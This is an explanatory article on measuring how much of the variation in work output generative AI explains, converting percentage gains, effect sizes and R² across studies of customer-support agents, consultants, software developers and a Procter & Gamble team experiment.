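# How much of the variation in work output generative AI explains, for individuals and for teams

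## What it means for AI to explain variance in output

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code and other material on request. Many studies have measured how much more people produce with it, but they report their results in different units. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer phased in an AI assistant. Access to it raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, had staff at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Differences between these four conditions account for about 2 percent of the variation in the quality of the ideas.

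The 15 percent figure for support agents and the 2 percent figure for product developers measure different things, and a single group of workers can produce both. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that AI matters a great deal to support agents and hardly at all to product developers.

### Ten workers

Suppose ten people do the same job. Five of them work without AI and finish 5, 13, 20, 27 and 35 tasks in a week. The other five have AI and finish 8, 16, 23, 30 and 38. The averages are 20 and 23.

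The *percentage gain* is the difference in average output divided by the average without AI. Here that is 3/20, or 15 percent. It doesn't depend on how much the workers differ from one another, but it does need a scale with a real zero. Counts of tasks or words have one, but quality ratings usually don't. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the researchers rescaled the scores so that people working alone without AI average zero, which makes a percentage gain over that group impossible to calculate. In studies that measure time, a 50 percent cut in time per task is a 100 percent gain in output per hour.

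*Variance* measures how much the workers differ. To calculate it, we square each worker's distance from the average and then average the squares. For the five workers without AI, the distances are −15, −7, 0, 7 and 15, and the variance is 109.6. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 10.5 tasks, which is roughly how far a typical worker is from the average. Dividing the standard deviation by the average of 20 gives the *coefficient of variation*, 0.52. The group with AI has the same variance, because in this example AI adds 3 tasks to every worker's week.

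The *standardised mean difference*, or d, is the difference in average output divided by the standard deviation within groups. Here it is 3/10.5, or 0.29, so AI moves the average worker by a bit more than a quarter of the normal spread between workers. Because d has no units, it can be compared between a study that counts tasks and one that scores essays. It tends to be too high in small samples, and a corrected version, Hedges' g, adjusts for this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, chose g for its common scale and its small-sample correction when they pooled 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without AI, from 420 papers. They found an average g of 0.53. They warn that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale doesn't make gains in them equivalent for practical decisions.

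*Variance explained*, or R², is the share of the overall variance that comes from the gap between the two groups' averages. The ten workers together have an average of 21.5 tasks and a variance of 111.85. Each group's average lies 1.5 tasks from the overall average, so the gap between the groups accounts for 1.5 squared, or 2.25, of that variance. The other 109.6 is variance within the groups. R² is therefore 2.25 divided by 111.85, or 2.0 percent.

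AI raises output by 15 percent in this office and explains 2 percent of the variance in it. The other 98 percent comes from differences between workers that AI did not change, such as the gap between one who finishes 5 tasks a week and one who finishes 35. "Explains" means only that someone guessing each worker's output would cut their average squared error by 2 percent if they knew who had AI. This share, R², is the same whether AI raises or lowers output by a given amount. If AI had lowered the output of each of its five users by 3 tasks a week, it would still explain 2 percent of the variance.

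### Converting one measure into another

Few studies report the share of variance that AI explains, so readers usually have to calculate it from published means, standard deviations or effect sizes. Two formulas are enough for most of these calculations.

The first turns a percentage gain into d:

d = percentage gain / coefficient of variation

Both quantities on the right are divided by the average without AI, so that average cancels and leaves the difference divided by the standard deviation. For the ten workers, 0.15/0.52 again gives 0.29.

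The second turns d into R², where p is the share of the sample that has AI:

R² = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

The calculation in the example can be written in general form. Let p be the share of the sample that is treated and d the gap between the group means, measured in within-group standard deviations. In those units, the variance within the groups is 1 and the variance between them is p(1 − p)d². R² is the between-group variance divided by the total, or p(1 − p)d²/(1 + p(1 − p)d²). When half the sample is treated, this simplifies to d²/(d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 gives an R² of about 6 percent. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give the same relation before squaring, as a correlation between the outcome and group membership.

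Their main point concerns p. The formula for d has no p in it, while R² shrinks as the two groups become more unequal in size. These values all come from the formula:

| d | R² if half have AI | R² if one in ten have AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% | 8.3% |

A teaching example from East Carolina University shows how much d and the share of variance explained can differ in the size of effect they suggest, even when both are correct. The example has 104 people in two groups of unequal size. The estimated d is large by the usual benchmarks, but group membership explains 3.7 percent of the variance, which is small to medium by the same family of benchmarks.

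The conversions are a little less exact on real data than on invented data. The R² formula requires a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of people, but most software divides by a slightly smaller number. For ten workers, the software's version of d is 0.26 and the corrected g is 0.23, and using 0.23 in the formula would give 1.3 percent instead of the true 2.0. For a few hundred people the discrepancy is negligible. McGrath and Meyer note that the conversions are also inexact when the two groups have unequal variances, and AI may well change the variance. If it does, a d that uses only the spread of the group without AI, as in the first formula, is an approximation however large the sample.

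### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that AI "explains variance" in output can mean at least four things.

One meaning is that *access to AI explains a share of the variance within an experiment*. The 2 percent for the ten workers and the Procter & Gamble figure are both of this kind. Because chance decides who gets AI, the figure can be read causally, as the share of the variance in these participants' output that came from who was given AI. It doesn't describe the company or the economy, where a different share of people has AI and workers may differ more or less than the participants did.

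The share of variance explained also depends on which outcome is measured. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, which produced 550 solutions, the four conditions explain 2.3 percent of the variance in the solutions' quality and 31.7 percent of the variance in their length, even though the people, the tool and the day were the same. (Both figures are adjusted R², which is slightly lower than R² to account for the number of predictors.) People working alone without AI wrote about 380 words on average, and those with AI wrote about 500 more. Pairs without AI wrote only about 30 more words than people alone without AI, so nearly all of the 31.7 percent must be due to AI.

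Another claim is that *how much people use AI predicts who produces more*. Here the measure is exposure, meaning how far a person or team actually has and uses AI, as distinct from being offered it. Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 147 software developers and found a rank correlation of 0.458 between how often they used AI coding tools and how productive they felt the tools made them. Squaring that gives 21 percent of the variance in ranks, a figure the survey doesn't itself report. This 21 percent isn't comparable to the 2 percent from Procter & Gamble, because the developers rated both their own use and their own gains, and people who find a tool helpful will use it more often.

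Records of behaviour remove the need for workers to rate themselves, but they don't remove self-selection. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs from developers' software and found that the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 a month among non-users. But the developers chose whether to use AI, and typing is a rough measure of output. Figures like these are useful for forecasting which workers or teams will produce more, but not for estimating what would happen if a light user became a heavy one.

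A third claim is that features of studies explain why their results differ. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates of what AI does for programmers' productivity and found an average g of 0.33. According to the statistic I², 99 percent of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between studies, called *heterogeneity*, rather than chance. Whether a study took place in a laboratory, a company or an open-source project accounted for about 36 percent of the heterogeneity.

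Here each data point is an estimate from a study, not an individual programmer's output. If half of a group has AI, the pooled g of 0.33 converts to an R² of about 2.6 percent. The paper therefore yields three shares of variation, 2.6, 36 and 99 percent, but only the 2.6 percent measures how much programmers' output differs because of AI. The 36 percent helps in judging whether a result from one kind of workplace is likely to hold in another.

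The last claim is that *AI changes the spread of output*. R² is close to useless for this. Suppose AI had pulled its five users towards the middle, so that they finished 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 tasks. The average would still be 20, so the percentage gain, d and R² would all be zero. But the standard deviation in that group would have dropped from 10.5 to 1.4, which would help a manager who needed predictable output.

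To measure spread, researchers have to compare the distributions, or at least the gains of different kinds of worker. The results go in different directions. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that AI helped everyone in their experiment but helped people with less education substantially more, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Among the support agents, too, less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) split customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba into five groups. With AI, response times fell by about 12 percent in the first group and rose by about 9 percent in the fifth (both calculated from the published coefficients).

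A narrower gap between two groups isn't quite the same as a narrower spread overall, because people with the same schooling or skill still differ. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment with 179 students who taught themselves a technical subject. Access to AI raised the average score, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its replies predicted the gains, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving students a map of the main concepts reduced the variance. At Procter & Gamble, AI improved the average idea but hardly changed the distance between the best and worst of the five ideas that each participant or pair produced, as in the example of the ten workers, who all improve while the differences between them remain.

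### People, teams and everything in between

All of these measures depend on the *level of analysis*, the unit whose output the researchers measure and compare. It can be a task, a person, a team, a firm or a code repository (the shared store of a software project's files). The level determines which variance R² is a share of. In the customer-support study, the unit is one agent in one month, so the variance includes changes in each agent's output from month to month as well as differences between agents. At Procter & Gamble, each pair submitted one solution and counted as one unit, so the 791 participants were counted as 309 individuals and 241 pairs. The data can therefore show whether pairs with AI did better than pairs without it, but not which partner AI helped.

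A figure for one level doesn't carry over to another, partly because a team's total or average smooths out some of the differences between its members. The pooled g from Maier and colleagues has this problem because it combines studies of 3,535 participants with studies of 6,355 repositories. Some effects are divided by the standard deviation between programmers and others by the standard deviation between software projects, so they may not be comparable.

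The level at which AI is assigned also matters. Suppose the ten workers share an office and five of them, chosen at random, get AI. If those five pass on what they learn, their colleagues might each finish 2 more tasks a week, so the averages become 22 without AI and 23 with it. The measured gain falls from 15 percent to under 5, and R² falls to about 0.2 percent, even though the office is producing more than before. The measured gain can also be too high. If the amount of work is fixed and the AI users each take 3 tasks from their colleagues, the averages are 17 and 23, an apparent gain of 35 percent, although the office's total output hasn't changed.

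Randomising AI access within teams therefore measures the difference between teammates with and without AI, and misses any effect that reaches both. Shared learning may be one such effect. *EngThrive* (2026), which proposes measuring software developers' work by speed, ease and quality, reports that each developer perceives larger gains from AI as more of their teammates use it, and attributes this to shared learning. These gains are only perceived, and teams that adopt AI together may differ from others in other ways. But if the pattern is real, someone who uses AI while their colleagues don't will gain less from it than they would if their colleagues used it too.

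This matters less than usual in customer support. Managers there sent members of the same team to AI training at different times, so agents got access one by one, but they handled their chats alone and the quality of one agent's work did not directly affect another's. Members of a product or software team depend much more on each other's work.

Randomising whole teams deals with the problem, because everyone in a team either has AI or doesn't, and the team's output includes any effects members have on each other. But it makes the experiment smaller, since ten workers in five pairs give five random assignments instead of ten. Measuring each member separately doesn't fully make up for this, because members of a team tend to resemble each other, and the more alike they are, the less information each extra member adds. The *intra-team correlation* measures this resemblance, from 0 (no more alike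 than strangers) to 1 (identical). Randomising individuals also estimates a different effect, that of one person having AI while the rest of the team stays as it is, whereas randomising teams estimates the effect of the whole team having it.

### The R² under a regression table

Most of these studies report an R², but it is nearly always the wrong figure for judging how much variance AI explains. A regression predicts output from several variables at once, and the reported R² is the share of variance that those variables explain together.

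In the customer-support study, the simplest regression controls for the calendar month and the agent's location, and has an R² of 0.249. Adding a personal baseline for each agent, which absorbs all the lasting differences between strong and weak agents, raises the R² to 0.562. Also controlling for months of experience raises it to 0.575. Over the same three regressions, the estimated effect of AI falls from 0.47 extra resolutions an hour to 0.37 and then to 0.30. The last regression explains more than half of the variation in output mostly because some agents are reliably better than others, not because of AI.

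The same thing happens on a smaller scale at Procter & Gamble. Adding controls such as seniority and previous use of AI raises the adjusted R² for quality from 0.023 to 0.048, while the effect of AI on people working alone barely changes (from 0.373 to 0.370 standard deviations). Even the 0.023 doesn't reflect AI alone, because the regression also includes the effect of working in pairs. Some regressions explain variance in something other than output. Looi, for example, reports one that explains 29.5 percent of the variance in developers' intention to use AI more.

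A reader can calculate AI's own share from such a table, which gives a standard error for each estimate. The estimate divided by its standard error is the t statistic. McGrath and Meyer's formula linking t to d implies that, for two groups, R² equals t²/(t² + df), where df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of things the regression estimates. For the ten workers, t is 0.41 and df is 8, which again gives 2.0 percent. When the regression has controls, the same expression gives the *partial R²*, which is AI's share of the variance that the controls leave unexplained.

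In the final customer-support regression, which puts the gain in output at 15 percent, the estimate is 0.301 and the standard error 0.0329, so t is about 9.1. With 12,295 monthly observations and a baseline for each of some 2,000 agents, df is around 10,000, and the partial R² comes to about 0.8 percent. This is a rough calculation from the published table. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for repeated observations of each agent, which usually makes them larger than the formula assumes, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The share also covers only the variation left after the personal baselines removed lasting differences between agents, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2 percent from Procter & Gamble.

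## What studies of individual workers find

Most studies of generative AI at work measure the output of individuals. The first experiments, in 2023, used chatbots that have since been replaced. The newest data, from 2026, cover coding agents, which write and run code for a programmer. The studies differ in whether people did tasks set by researchers or their own jobs, and in whether access to AI was randomly assigned.

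### Two early experiments

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to ChatGPT.

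On the second task, people who weren't offered ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those who could use it took 11 minutes less, a fall of 40 percent, or 0.75 standard deviations. Their grades were 18 percent higher, or 0.45 standard deviations (a chart in the same paper gives 0.41). About 80 percent of the people with access used ChatGPT, and so did 10 to 20 percent of the others, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these differences. Noy and Zhang's draft of March 2023 has slightly different numbers because it covered 444 people.

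*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment that tested the more capable GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half of them did 18 product-development tasks, chosen because the researchers expected AI to do them well. The others worked on a business problem chosen because the researchers expected AI to do it badly. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

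On the product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. Their work also scored much higher for quality, at 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the introduction, against 4.38 without AI. On the business problem, AI made consultants less accurate. Without it, 84 percent got the right answer, compared with 71 percent with GPT-4 alone and 60 percent with GPT-4 and the introduction. AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct (not 19 percent, as the paper's summary has it), a relative drop of about 22 percent (calculated from the published means). Their answers were nevertheless more persuasive, with higher scores for coherence.

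### Workers doing their own jobs

The writing tasks in Noy and Zhang's study suited a chatbot because they were short, could be described in a brief prompt, and needed no knowledge of a particular company. The two economists expected smaller gains in ordinary work.

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues fits that expectation. The assistant, which used the older model GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies. Agents could ignore the suggestions and followed only 38 percent of them on average. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Much of that 47 percent gap (calculated) is not due to AI, because the agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Comparing agents with their own earlier record, and allowing for growing experience, lowers the estimated gain from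 AI to 15 percent.

Managers decided when most agents got access, so the timing was not random. A pilot that randomised about 50 workers gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of which agents were in its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else. Another check used the date AI first reached an agent's company, office and team, and found a larger effect of 0.55 extra resolutions an hour instead of 0.30.

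*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three randomised trials covering 1,521 software developers at Microsoft, 316 at the consulting company Accenture and 3,030 at an anonymous manufacturer. The trials tested a version of GitHub Copilot that suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08 percent more of them. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

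The 26 percent is the estimated gain for developers who took up Copilot because the trial gave them access. Many didn't take it up, and at Microsoft only 44 percent of developers adopted it in the first 29 weeks. Over the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 4.66 percent, with a standard error of 3.56, so the effect of the offer could well be zero. The researchers scale this estimate up to allow for low take-up, which gives about 20 percent for the same months but also increases the uncertainty.

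*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two newer tools that do more than complete a line of code, between January and April 2026. It followed engineers who started using an agent in the first full week of January, and estimated what they would have produced without one from the output of colleagues who never used one. The adopters merged 24.0 percent more pull requests than this estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 14.5 to 33.7. (To merge a pull request is to accept its changes into the shared code.) The gain was still there in March and April. Microsoft's engineers already had earlier versions of Copilot, so the 24 percent is in addition to any gain from those tools.

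Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in their own weeks without any, and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more days. The researchers treat this pattern as an association, and it isn't evidence that more use would bring the same gain to everyone. An engineer who has many small coding jobs in a week will use the agent more and merge more, whatever the agent contributes.

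The rollout study has other weaknesses. Engineers chose whether to adopt, and the three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A useful check, which treated October 2025 as the rollout date, found no effect (−1.1 percent). The researchers also note that earlier studies disagree, including one by the research group METR in which AI made 16 developers 19 percent slower. Randomised evidence on current tools may arrive soon. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* as completed in August 2026. The trial gave developers at an Indian IT company no AI, a weaker model or a choice of stronger ones for a day of programming.

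### The same results as variance explained

The table converts these results to the scales from the previous section. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published numbers. A positive d means people did better with AI, and every R² assumes that half the sample has AI. The consultants' rows compare people who had GPT-4 without the introduction to people who had no AI. The last row is the experiment in which students taught themselves a technical subject. Cells are blank where the published figures aren't enough to calculate a value.

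| Study and outcome | Mean without AI | SD without AI | Change with AI | d | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang: minutes per task | 27 | | 40% less time | 0.75 | 12.3%* |
| Noy and Zhang: grade | 3.80 | | +18% | 0.45 | 4.8%* |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*: quality | 4.38 | 0.45 | +30%* | 2.43* | 60%* |
| Same: share of tasks completed | 0.82 | 0.17 | +11%* | 0.55* | 6.9%* |
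| Same: time taken | 5,023 | 827 | 28% less time* | 1.15* | 25%* |
| Same: correct answer to the business problem | 0.84 | 0.36 | −15%* | −0.32* | 2.4%* |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | | +15% | | |
| Same: minutes per chat | 43 | 24 | 8.5% less time | 0.16* | 0.6%* |
| Cui and colleagues: pull requests | | | +26% | | |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues: merged pull requests | | | +24% | | |
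| Anand and Idan: exam score | 0.48 | 0.23 | +17%* | 0.33* | 2.6%* |

Some entries are less precise than they look. Noy and Zhang calculated d using the standard deviation on the first task, before any participant had ChatGPT, so it isn't quite the d that the R² formula requires. For the support agents, it is unclear whether the 24 minutes is the spread between individual chats or between agents' averages.

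AI explains 60 percent of the variance in the quality of the consultants' work, a far larger share than for any other outcome in the table. The consultants' percentage gain in quality is less than twice the writers' gain in grades, but their d is more than five times as large because the quality of their work varied so little without AI. Its coefficient of variation was 0.10, compared with about 0.40 for the writers' grades (calculated by dividing the percentage gain by d).

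The consultants' scores were so close together for at least two reasons. BCG hires around 1 percent of its applicants, which leaves a fairly uniform group. Each consultant also has a single quality score for a whole series of tasks, so good and bad luck on particular tasks tends to cancel out. The writers, by contrast, received grades for one short text, and graders often disagreed about the same text (the correlation between two graders was 0.44). That disagreement adds variance to the grades that AI can't explain.

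Pull requests are at the other extreme. Cui and colleagues publish standard deviations only for an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42 percent of the participants. The remaining developers without AI averaged 0.08 pull requests, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the coefficient of variation was about 3. In a group that varied this much, a 26 percent gain would be an effect size (d) of about 0.08, and AI would explain about 0.2 percent of the variance (both calculated).

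This can't fill the gap in the table, because the trials in the main analysis involved different developers. Those at Microsoft averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, against 0.13 in the main Accenture trial. Developers who complete more pull requests probably vary less relative to their average, so a given percentage gain would explain more of the variance. But low take-up reduces the share explained by *access* to Copilot, which depends on the gain from being offered it. That gain was under 5 percent in the early months of these trials.

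Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for pull requests. They also excluded engineers who merged very few or very many before the rollout, so even their full data would understate how much Microsoft's engineers differ.

### What the pooled estimates add

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, gathered 45 papers on AI in real work tasks and converted the results to percentages where they could. This left 1,161 estimates from 41 studies, 33 of which randomly assigned access to AI. Their preferred average is a 17 percent gain in productivity. Most of the studies concern individuals, but some measure other units, such as start-ups.

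The 17 percent depends heavily on how the estimates are combined. The average is 26 percent if every estimate counts equally, but falls to 1.5 percent under the assumption that all the studies measure one true effect, which lets the most precise estimates dominate. That assumption is hard to defend because the studies cover work as different as programming, tutoring and writing short stories. Coupé and Wu also report very high heterogeneity, with an I² of 99.9 percent. Their preferred method allows effects to differ and accounts for the similarity of estimates from the same study.

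Coupé and Wu also looked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results. Small, imprecise studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if insignificant results go unpublished, the small studies that remain will show larger effects. Coupé and Wu found signs of this and tried two standard corrections. The first assumes that bias grows in proportion to a study's standard error, and it lowers the average to 7.4 percent. The second assumes that bias grows with the square of the standard error, and it leaves the average at 16.7 percent. By convention, researchers use the second correction once the first has shown an effect different from zero, as the headline figure does. A more cautious reader could reasonably use a figure between 7 and 17 percent.

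Headlines run higher than either. Among the 20 papers that put a percentage in their abstract, the average was 33 percent.

The d for a 17 percent gain depends on the coefficient of variation. It would be 1.7 with the consultants' coefficient of 0.10, but less than 0.06 with the coefficient of 3 from the abandoned Accenture trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling standardised differences. For people working alone, the average g is 0.53 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.61). If half the sample has AI, this corresponds to 6.6 percent of the variance, with an interval of 4.8 to 8.5 percent (all calculated). This is the best single figure for how much AI explains in experiments on individuals, but it isn't specific to employees. Many of the experiments are on education, medicine and creative work, and people doing small online tasks for pay on crowdwork websites gained less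 than others did.

The narrow interval is for the average effect, and the effect in any particular workplace could be quite different. Vaccaro and colleagues found an I² of 92.9 percent, which means that most of the variation in results reflected real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. The effect was larger where the AI alone beat the human alone, and where people and AI divided the work between them. These comparisons are exploratory, since studies that share one feature tend to share others.

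Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of small-study effects, the pattern that made Coupé and Wu suspect publication bias. Their plot of effect size against precision was lopsided. A standard procedure for filling in missing studies added none, but they say this result is not conclusive. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excluded unpublished null results as well as weak studies. If the average effect is too high, the 6.6 percent figure is too high as well.

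AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records to select the 420 papers, and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model check more, so some errors in the underlying numbers are likely to remain.

### Who gains

Of the papers that Coupé and Wu collected, 26 reported who benefited most. In 16, people with less skill or experience benefited most. In six, it depended on the outcome, and in the other four, the best performers gained most or everyone gained about equally.

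Customer support is the clearest case of novices gaining most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their speed, resolution rate and customer ratings before they had AI. With AI, the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36 percent, from about 1.4 to 1.9 (calculated). The highest fifth showed no significant change. Experience mattered separately from skill. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing. New agents who had AI from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, and agents who started without it took eight to ten months to reach that level.

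Agents who happen to have a bad month usually do better in the next one anyway, which could explain part of the improvement among the weakest agents. The researchers checked for this and saw no sign that the best agents slipped back as the worst recovered. They suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. Its makers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it, and after less skilled agents started using it, their wording became more like that of more skilled agents.

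Some of the gain seems to have come from learning. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had often ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

In Cui and colleagues' trials, too, junior and less productive developers gained more from being offered Copilot. But less experienced developers were also more likely to use it, so it isn't fully clear how much of their larger gain came from using Copilot more and how much from benefiting more when they used it.

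The pattern looks different with coding agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who all used the agents three days a week. Mid-level engineers gained about 21 percent, while more junior engineers and more senior managers gained more. Employees in their first year gained the most, but their output may have been rising anyway as they settled in. One developer in the company's own survey thought the agents best suited to senior people, who can break a job into pieces and check the results. That skill matters less when a tool only suggests the next reply or line of code, so novices' larger gains may be partly specific to the older tools.

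### What happens to the spread between workers

AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers if the weaker ones gain more from it, as they did in an experiment by Cruces, Gálvez, Lombardi and colleagues with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The participants solved a general business problem online, outside any company, so their schooling varied more than it does in most workplaces. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.139 higher with it. Assuming the two groups were equally large, education explained 7.0 percent of the variance in scores without AI and 0.5 percent with it (calculated). A gap remained in a later exercise without AI, so the less educated participants had not caught up in underlying skill.

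Noy and Zhang's experiment shows how such narrowing can happen. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. The first grade could therefore predict roughly 17 percent of the variance in second-task grades without ChatGPT and 2 percent with it (calculated by squaring the correlations). With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades kept their grades and saved time.

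Most of the writers had handed in ChatGPT's text with few or no changes. Time spent editing was unrelated to the grade, and the finished texts scored no higher than ChatGPT's unedited output. When everyone submits roughly what the same chatbot wrote, differences in writing skill matter much less. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people often fail to improve on AI. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

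In the BCG experiment, by contrast, the overall spread in quality and speed grew, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it among the experiments in which AI narrowed the spread in performance. The published standard deviation of quality on the product tasks is 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the introduction. The difference between 0.45 and 0.61 is too large to attribute to chance in groups of about 130 people. For time taken, the standard deviation is 81 percent higher with GPT-4 than without it (calculated). AI may well have helped the weaker consultants most and still created new differences, for instance between people who relied on it heavily and those who barely used it.

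Anand and Idan directly measured the spread of exam scores among 179 students who had spent three days learning how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with any other resources. The standard deviation was 0.26 with ChatGPT and 0.23 without, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The ChatGPT group also had a higher average score, so the spread relative to the average was nearly the same (the coefficients of variation, calculated from the means and standard deviations, are 0.46 and 0.48 respectively). More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20 against 9), which could have distorted these figures.

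Beginners gained more from ChatGPT than advanced students did, but only if they were good at questioning it and judging its answers. Beginners who received a map of the main topics along with ChatGPT averaged 0.45 on the exam (standard deviation 0.14), compared with 0.38 (0.22) for those with ChatGPT alone. The evidence that the map raised the average is weak, but the students who were worst at using ChatGPT seem to have benefited most from the map. Requiring another group of beginners to study for four hours a day instead of three neither raised their average nor narrowed their spread.

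## Team experiments and the view that AI stands in for a teammate

Researchers have run far fewer experiments with AI on teams than on individuals. The one at Procter & Gamble is the most useful for comparing the two, because people working alone and in pairs did the same kind of task with the same tool, and experts rated all the results on the same scale. AI improved individuals' work about two and a half times as much as it improved pairs' work. The researchers attribute this difference to AI doing part of a colleague's job, so that people who already have a colleague gain less from it.

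### The Procter & Gamble experiment

New products at Procter & Gamble begin in very small groups that combine research and development (R&D) staff with commercial staff. *The Cybernetic Teammate* recreated that early stage in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The participants came from four business units, such as baby care and grooming, in Europe and the Americas. Each person or pair tackled a real problem from their own unit, which might call for a new product, new packaging or a new way of selling in shops. They wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a proposal. The researchers picked the best proposals within each condition to go to the unit's leaders, so people without AI did not compete with people who had it.

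The experiment randomly assigned people within each unit and region to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. There were 154 people alone without AI, 155 people alone with AI, 115 pairs without AI and 126 pairs with AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist, who mostly didn't know each other and worked together over a video call. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop), and everyone assigned to use it got an hour of training first.

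Experts with business and technical backgrounds scored the proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or under which condition. Each proposal received more than three independent scores on average. The table gives the scores in standard deviations of the group that worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Quality (standard deviations) | Length (words) | Share in the top tenth for quality |
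|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| One person with AI | 0.373 | 886* | 7.7%* |
| Two people without AI | 0.245 | 412* | 9.5%* |
| Two people with AI | 0.392 | 925* | 15.0%* |

An asterisk marks a figure calculated by adding a published difference to the average for people alone without AI.

AI raised the quality of individuals' proposals by 0.373 standard deviations and that of pairs' proposals by 0.147 (0.392 with AI minus 0.245 without it). The gain for individuals is well beyond what chance would produce, but the gain for pairs is not (p = 0.242). If AI had no effect on pairs, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent interval for pairs, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −0.10 to 0.39, so AI may have slightly harmed their proposals or may have helped them as much as it helped individuals.

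If half of each sample has AI, these gains imply that AI explains 3.4 percent of the variance in quality for individuals and 0.5 percent for pairs (both calculated). The calculation assumes that scores are equally spread out in all four conditions, and the published standard errors suggest that they nearly were. The spread was smallest among individuals with AI, at about 0.86, and allowing for this would raise the figure for individuals to about 3.9 percent.

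The effects look a little larger in percentage terms. Using the original scores, the researchers estimate that, compared with individuals without AI, quality was 9.6 percent higher for individuals with AI, 6.3 percent higher for pairs without AI and 10.2 percent higher for pairs with AI. AI therefore improved the pairs' proposals by about 3.7 percent (calculated). These percentages are only a rough guide because the rating scale has no true zero. The implied coefficient of variation is about 0.26, between those for the BCG consultants' very uniform work (0.10) and the grades of Noy and Zhang's writers (about 0.40).

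### How the gap depends on the outcome

When the outcome is length, AI has about the same effect for individuals and pairs. It added about 505 words to an individual's proposal and about 513 words to a pair's (calculated). It explains about 31 percent of the variance in length among individuals and at least 30 percent among pairs (both calculated from the published standard errors). Depending on the outcome measured, AI in this experiment therefore explains either about seven times as much of the variance for individuals as for pairs, or about as much for both.

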